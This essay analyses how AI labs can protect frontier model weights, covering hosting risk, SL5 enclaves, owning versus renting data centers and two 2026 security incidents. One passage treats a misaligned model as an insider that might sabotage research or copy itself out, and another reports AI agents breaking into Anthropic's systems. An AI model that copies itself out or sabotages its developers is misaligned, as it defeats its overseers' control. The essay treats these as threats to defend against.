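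Their essay doesn't cite a case in which someone stole weights this way. Much of the danger comes from sharing a building rather than from crossing a border, so a dedicated, well-guarded site in Norway could be safer than a shared one in Virginia. Still, a foreign site is harder for the lab to inspect because of the distance, and the local government can compel the operator. Anthropic already serves Claude in Europe and Asia, according to Converge Digest, but Anthropic says the vast majority of the new capacity from its deal with Google and Broadcom will be in the United States.

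### Matching models to hosts

A lab can reduce the damage from a weak host by giving it only less capable models. In the invented example, the lab would keep its best model at the two stronger hosts, where the yearly risk is 4.0 percent, and run an older model at all three. A thief at the weakest host would then get only the older, less valuable model.

The SL5 Standard allows this kind of sorting. Its protections for weights apply to "covered models", which pass a capability threshold that the lab sets. But a lab under commercial pressure could set the threshold high enough to leave out every model it sells. Customers usually want the newest model, and Anthropic advertises Claude as the only frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds. An older model may also have been the lab's best only a few months earlier.

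The lab would have to use its encryption keys to enforce which models run on which hosts. Otherwise, attackers could target software like Anthropic's that assigns jobs to clouds, and might use it to send the best model to the weakest host. The lab's key management system should therefore release that model's key only to machines at approved hosts, whatever the routing software requests.

Keeping the strongest model at a single site lowers the risk further, to 2 percent with the invented figures. The site could be very large. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* describes a planned campus with two-thirds of the total power capacity Anthropic had contracted by October. A fire or power failure at the site would stop the model from running, but the lab could protect against losing the weights by keeping an encrypted backup elsewhere and holding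 the key itself. This would not create a second running copy.

A common minimum security standard for all hosts also reduces the risk. If the third host in the example improved until its risk was also 2 percent, the total risk would fall from 8.8 to 5.9 percent. Anthropic says it already applies its ASL-3 protections in every cloud it uses. But ASL-3 does not cover attacks by states that specifically target the company, so perfect compliance would not show that a host could withstand a top-tier state attacker. Shah and Feldman suggest that regulators set baseline rules for building access, staff screening and hardware checks at sensitive sites. Such rules would help a lab that needs capacity too urgently to negotiate hard over security.

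Dropping the weak host brings the example back to 4.0 percent, but this is harder once the lab has signed a long contract. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments as non-cancelable, including minimum-spend deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic can end those three deals if the supplier commits a serious breach of contract and doesn't fix it. A lab should therefore define specific security failures as serious breaches before it signs.

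The risk also accumulates over a long contract. At 8.8 percent a year, the chance of at least one theft over six years is about 42 percent, compared with about 22 percent for the two stronger hosts alone.

Anthropic is trying to rely less on cloud providers. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reports early talks about leasing up to a gigawatt of data center capacity directly from a developer. If Anthropic keeps its existing clouds during the change, its number of hosts will increase for several years before it falls.

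### One facility, or many regions

Under SL5, each Weight Enclave must stay in one facility, but a lab may keep copies of its weights in several enclaves, run by different operators, if it moves large files between them on encrypted disks. Each new enclave is expensive because it needs its own shielded racks, vetted staff and inspections. In an ordinary cloud, a lab can add a copy in another region over the network within hours.

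Serving customers worldwide doesn't necessarily require a copy of the weights on every continent. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a round trip to a data center 10,000 kilometers away takes about a tenth of a second. That is a small delay for a chatbot whose answer takes several seconds. Laws and customers' rules about where data may go, and a shortage of capacity at any one site, are probably stronger reasons for local copies. Serving everyone from one site would reduce the number of copies, but the site still wouldn't meet SL5 if the public could reach it.

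The rule has a greater effect on training. Thiergart and colleagues describe one speculative way to train across enclaves, with couriers carrying disks of proposed corrections between sites once a day. In the eight-accelerator test by Asad and Grunseid, each protected training step took 15.8 seconds, which would allow about 5,500 steps a day. At that rate, the sites would have to work separately for thousands of steps between deliveries, which calls for a different training method. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether even several encryption devices in a row could secure a long-distance link against a state. If they could, the rule might be relaxed, and a lab could train one model across several sites.

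### Splitting one model between hosts

A lab could try to reduce the risk by running the first half of the model's layers on one host and the second half on another, so that a thief would have to rob both. With a 2 percent risk at each host, the chance of losing both halves in a year is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent. That is about a hundredth of the 4.0 percent risk when each host holds a full copy.

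However, the hosts would have to exchange intermediate results for every token. If each result is 16,000 two-byte numbers, it takes up 32 kilobytes, or 8,000 times as much as the token's four bytes of text. A link capped at 1 megabit a second could then carry only about four tokens a second, compared with 30,000 as plain text. Handling 30,000 tokens a second would require a link of nearly 8 gigabits a second, enough to copy out a terabyte in about 17 minutes. The SL5 Standard requires transfers too large for an enclave's outbound cap to travel on encrypted disks, which would be far too slow for a model that is answering users.

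Half a model also has some value to a thief, who could train new layers to replace the missing ones. This would probably cost much less than training a whole model, especially if the thief had also recorded the results passing between the hosts.

Shared hardware weakens the protection further. If 1 percentage point of each host's risk comes from a flaw in a chip that both use, the chance of losing both halves rises from 0.04 percent to about 1 percent. A lab would therefore need two hosts with different chips as well as different staff. It would also have to keep every copy of each half away from the host that runs the other half.

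## The case for labs owning their own sites

Each extra host adds employees, contractors and software that a lab can't supervise. A lab could instead own a site, which means buying the building and the machines and employing the guards and technicians itself. The argument that this would protect its weights better rests on five powers of an owner:

1. It chooses and vets everyone who enters.
2. It controls construction and deliveries.
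3. It sets the cap on outgoing traffic.
4. It can halt work without asking anyone.
5. It can make one security chief responsible for the whole site.

An owner does have these powers, but how much they add to security depends on whether the lab would use them better than a good operator would, and on how many a tenant could get by contract.

### Guards and technicians

Thiergart and colleagues call for an insider threat team that combines computer security, personnel, legal and physical security staff and can suspend a person's access when warning signs appear. On an owned site, they all work for the lab. On a rented site, the operator's managers may know that a technician has fallen out with his supervisor, while the lab's analysts know that a server he repaired restarted at an odd hour. Neither company has both facts unless the two agree to share them.

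Large cloud providers have had much longer than AI labs to build security teams. Jeffrey Ladish, who heads the nonprofit Palisade Research, said in a February 2024 talk that Anthropic's security team in 2022 had been two people working part time, and that it had since grown to a few dozen and was due to double. A lab that took over a campus would need many more people, including guards and repair staff, and would have to train them while the site was running.

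The number of qualified staff also matters for two-person rules. The NIST guidance that the SL5 Standard builds on suggests rotating the people who jointly approve sensitive operations, so that no two can easily plan a theft together. Ten qualified people can form only 45 pairs, whereas 200 can form 19,900.

Experience doesn't guarantee good security, though. Ladish described how Lapsus$, a hacking group made up largely of teenagers, stole source code from both Microsoft and NVIDIA in 2022. At NVIDIA the group also took 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords. It got in by tricking people and needed no unknown software flaws. The thefts were from corporate networks, so they are weak evidence about how well Microsoft guards its data centers.

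When a lab owns its sites, every technician there also becomes one of its own insiders. Google runs its own data centers, and in March 2024 the Justice Department announced an indictment accusing a Google engineer of moving AI trade secrets from the company's network to a personal account while secretly affiliated with AI companies in China. Owning the buildings gives a company little protection against someone who already has access to its network.

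### Contractors and parts

The SL5 draft asks an organization to list its critical components, keep a register of approved suppliers, and inspect deliveries for counterfeits and tampering. A lab that owns its site can refuse a delivery at the gate. It also chooses the land and can lay out fences and inner checkpoints so that guards notice intruders well before they reach the machines. A tenant that signs on before construction can ask for all of this too, but has to renegotiate whenever the threat changes.

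A lab that owns its data center still relies on dozens of other companies. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter, which many firms helped develop. Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure firms and used that access to reach others, even though the US government had strong reasons to protect the designs. Buying a data center is a real gain, but it removes only one company the lab has to trust, the operator. The lab still has to trust the chip makers and its other suppliers.

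A lab also can't always buy a safer part. IAPS warns that AI data centers depend on some components made in China, and it wants governments to map these supply chains and move them elsewhere. A single lab that refuses these components can't create a new industry to supply replacements.

### Stopping a theft in progress

An owner that discovers a theft can cut the outgoing cable or the power at once, while a tenant may have to find the right manager, explain the problem and wait. The damage from that delay depends mostly on the bandwidth cap. The table shows how much of a one-terabyte model a thief could take by filling the link until someone cuts it.

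| Outbound cap | Taken in ten minutes | Taken in one day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | Under 0.01% | About 1% |
| 100 megabits a second | 0.75% | All of it |
| 10 gigabits a second | 75% | All of it |

If outbound data is capped at a low rate, a tenant could spend a day arguing with the operator and still lose only 1 percent of the model, whereas on a fast link even an owner would have to react within minutes. The cap therefore matters more than the power to halt transfers, and a tenant can have both by installing its own limiter in its own locked room, where it can unplug the device itself.

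Neither power helps until someone notices the theft. IAPS reports that Chinese state hackers have stayed hidden in critical US networks for months or even years, long enough to copy a model out even over a slow link.

Being able to shut machines down matters more for dangers other than theft. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as an insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out, and they plan specific defenses in later versions. A lab facing such a model would want to switch off machines without going through an operator's control plane, which the model might already have reached. A lab that is the only tenant on a campus could negotiate for a physical power switch, but a shared cloud's operator would probably refuse, because the same equipment may serve other customers.

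### One person in charge

IAPS ranks weaknesses among the most urgent to fix when responsibility for defending against them is split between several vendors and providers. If the lab inspects the servers, the operator guards the doors and a contractor maintains the cooling, each can assume that someone else has checked the loading dock. A lab that owns its site can make one security chief responsible for all of these checks, so that none is left to someone else.

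But under the SL5 draft that chief may also be the official who approves the site, and a lab that owns its site has fewer outsiders who might object. IAPS notes that OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, with no link to a foreign government. That judgment may have been correct, but the authorities had no chance to check it at the time. A lease can require the lab and the operator to report breaches to each other, which gives at least one outside company a reason to ask questions.

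### Time and capital

The Abilene campus took about two and a half years to go from the first land clearing to the opening of all eight buildings. A lab that broke ground in January 2027 and built at that pace would finish in mid-2029, near the end of the period in which the SL5 Task Force wants labs to be ready. A smaller site could open sooner. Partners that already hold land and power connections can also save a lab time, which is probably the best practical argument for renting.

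The objection that labs can't afford their own sites is weaker than it was. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Anthropic reached a valuation of about $2 trillion when it joined the stock market in November 2026. Spending $50 billion, which is within the range Nevo gave for full-scale SL5 data centers, would be 2.5 percent of that. A valuation isn't cash, and the lab might prefer to spend the money on chips, but labs already pay for buildings through leases that last up to 20 years.

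Achieving SL5 may cost more than the property. Ladish guessed that it would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he said he had no well-calibrated estimate. A lab that rents would also pay much of that cost, through its rent and its own security staff. Owning and renting therefore differ mainly in who raises the money and who is left with an expensive building if demand falls, and less in total cost.

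### Two incidents in October 2026

Two events in October tested how well labs protect the places and systems they already control. Neither is known to have exposed model weights.

On October 9, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recorder in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company found the device on September 30, plugged into the back of a television. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded the engineer near the room about six times that month, although he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which filmed him entering and checking behind the television, according to the FBI. The company fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code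 or customer data.

Prosecutors later also alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. They also allege that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for his wife and infant son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

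The engineer pleaded not guilty on November 6 to the single charge, intercepting spoken communications. His lawyer said that the official was a relative by marriage and that the wife had left because of a visa problem, according to Ifeng, a Chinese news site that cited The Wall Street Journal. The lawyer also called the allegations "wholly out of character", according to *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (Forlini, 2026). By November 25 the engineer was free on bond, and his lawyer looked forward to defending the case, according to *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026).

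Whatever the verdict, someone got a recorder into a restricted room in OpenAI's own office. OpenAI found it about two days after the engineer allegedly planted it. If the charge is true, the lab's hiring checks failed, but it detected the recorder quickly.

Later in the month, the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies, and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal chat messages. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) summarizes a Washington Post report on the episode.

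Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. According to a fuller summary of the Post's report by Ifeng (凤凰网), Anthropic said the researchers did not reach model weights, AI system code or customers' conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the rules of its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

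Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the government, and Anthropic was less than a month from its stock market debut. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post. He said the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though he called the underlying risk common.

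These events weaken the assumption that a site becomes safe once the lab controls it. OpenAI already controlled its office, and owning servers would not have kept Cathedral out of software that Anthropic bought from someone else. But labs presumably guard their weights more strictly than their conference rooms and sales software, so the events don't show that a lab would run a data center badly.

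An intelligence service could also use the stolen salary data and private messages to choose which of a site's staff to approach. If a lab employed its own guards and technicians, its personnel systems would hold their records too, along with the detailed background forms that the SL5 draft calls for. Ladish recalled that Chinese state hackers once stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including information from similar forms. A lab that owns a site would need to protect its staff's files almost as carefully as the weights.

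### What owners have promised

Labs differ widely in how much of their infrastructure they own, which allows a rough comparison. Google DeepMind uses data centers that its parent company owns and runs, and Meta builds and runs most of its own. xAI, which develops Grok, is now part of SpaceX, and SpaceX runs the Colossus sites. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to own a frontier-scale data center, and partners will manage even the sites planned under Anthropic Direct.

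| Lab | Who owns its main sites | Published security commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Its parent company | SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, as of 2025 |
| Meta | Mostly Meta | No RAND level that is easy to find |
| xAI | SpaceX, its parent company | No RAND level that is easy to find |
| OpenAI | Partners | No concrete measures for its most dangerous models, as of 2025 |
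| Anthropic | Partners | ASL-3, which excludes states that specifically target the company |

The entries for Google DeepMind and OpenAI come from Nevo's 2025 review of their policies. He noted that SL2 would not stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders. Anthropic, which rents, had by then promised protection against most non-state attackers. So owners have not published higher security levels than renters, and here the renter promised more.

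Google's sites aren't necessarily weaker. Its commitment shows only what it is willing to promise, and it may protect its weights far better than SL2 requires. The Financial Times ratings that placed OpenAI and Anthropic around SL3 didn't cover Google, Meta or xAI, so no public assessment compares owners with renters on the same terms. The table can't isolate the effect of ownership either, because it covers only five labs, which also differ in age, wealth and openness. It does show that owning the buildings hasn't been enough to make a lab aim publicly for SL5. The competitive pressure that Nevo describes applies to owners as much as to renters.

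A lab that owns its site may still share it with other companies, as SpaceX and Google do when they rent capacity to rival labs. An owner that wants the security of an exclusive site has to give up the rental income.

### Between renting and owning

A lab can get some of an owner's powers without buying a site, for example by putting its own machines in a leased hall and its own guards at the inner door. The landlord still runs the outer fence, power supply, cooling and fire system. The SL5 draft requires alarms on every way into the protected area. Guards must respond within 5 minutes if protected material is accessible outside approved containers, or within 15 minutes if it is locked inside them. The 5-minute limit probably applies to running servers. If the nearest guards work for the landlord, the lab depends on the landlord when an alarm goes off. It can test those guards with unannounced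 drills, or post enough of its own to respond first. It would also need its own power filters to avoid relying on the landlord's.

The lab could instead send its own staff to a site that a partner runs. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five people, and keeping a pair on duty takes ten, which costs little compared with a campus. Escorting repairs is more expensive, because ten teams of technicians working at once, day and night, would need about 50 escorts. The escorts must also know enough about hardware to recognize a device that doesn't belong in a server, and the contract must let them stop the work immediately.

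One advantage of this arrangement over full ownership is that a two-person rule can require one person from each company. Suppose a state has a 5 percent chance of recruiting the necessary technician at the operator and a 3 percent chance of recruiting the necessary guard at the lab. If the theft needs both people and the chances are independent, the state's chance of recruiting both is 0.15 percent. A lab that owns its site can also require two people, but they would share managers, background checks and personnel files, so one failure in the lab's vetting could let both through. The benefit disappears if the operator's staff can get in by another door or order a lone technician to open a server.

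A lab could also own one site for its most sensitive model and rent capacity for the models it sells. This suits a lab that uses its best model mainly for its own research. A small site is enough to run such a model, but training it there too requires a very large site, which takes longer to build and needs more capital.

If the lab trains the model on a rented campus and moves it afterwards, the operator's machines will already have held the weights. Nevo suggests that small pilot sites could serve as "emergency" facilities for models that turn out after training to need strong protection. Moving a model there would limit its later exposure, but the lab would still have to erase every checkpoint on the rented machines, and it could not be sure that nobody had already copied one.
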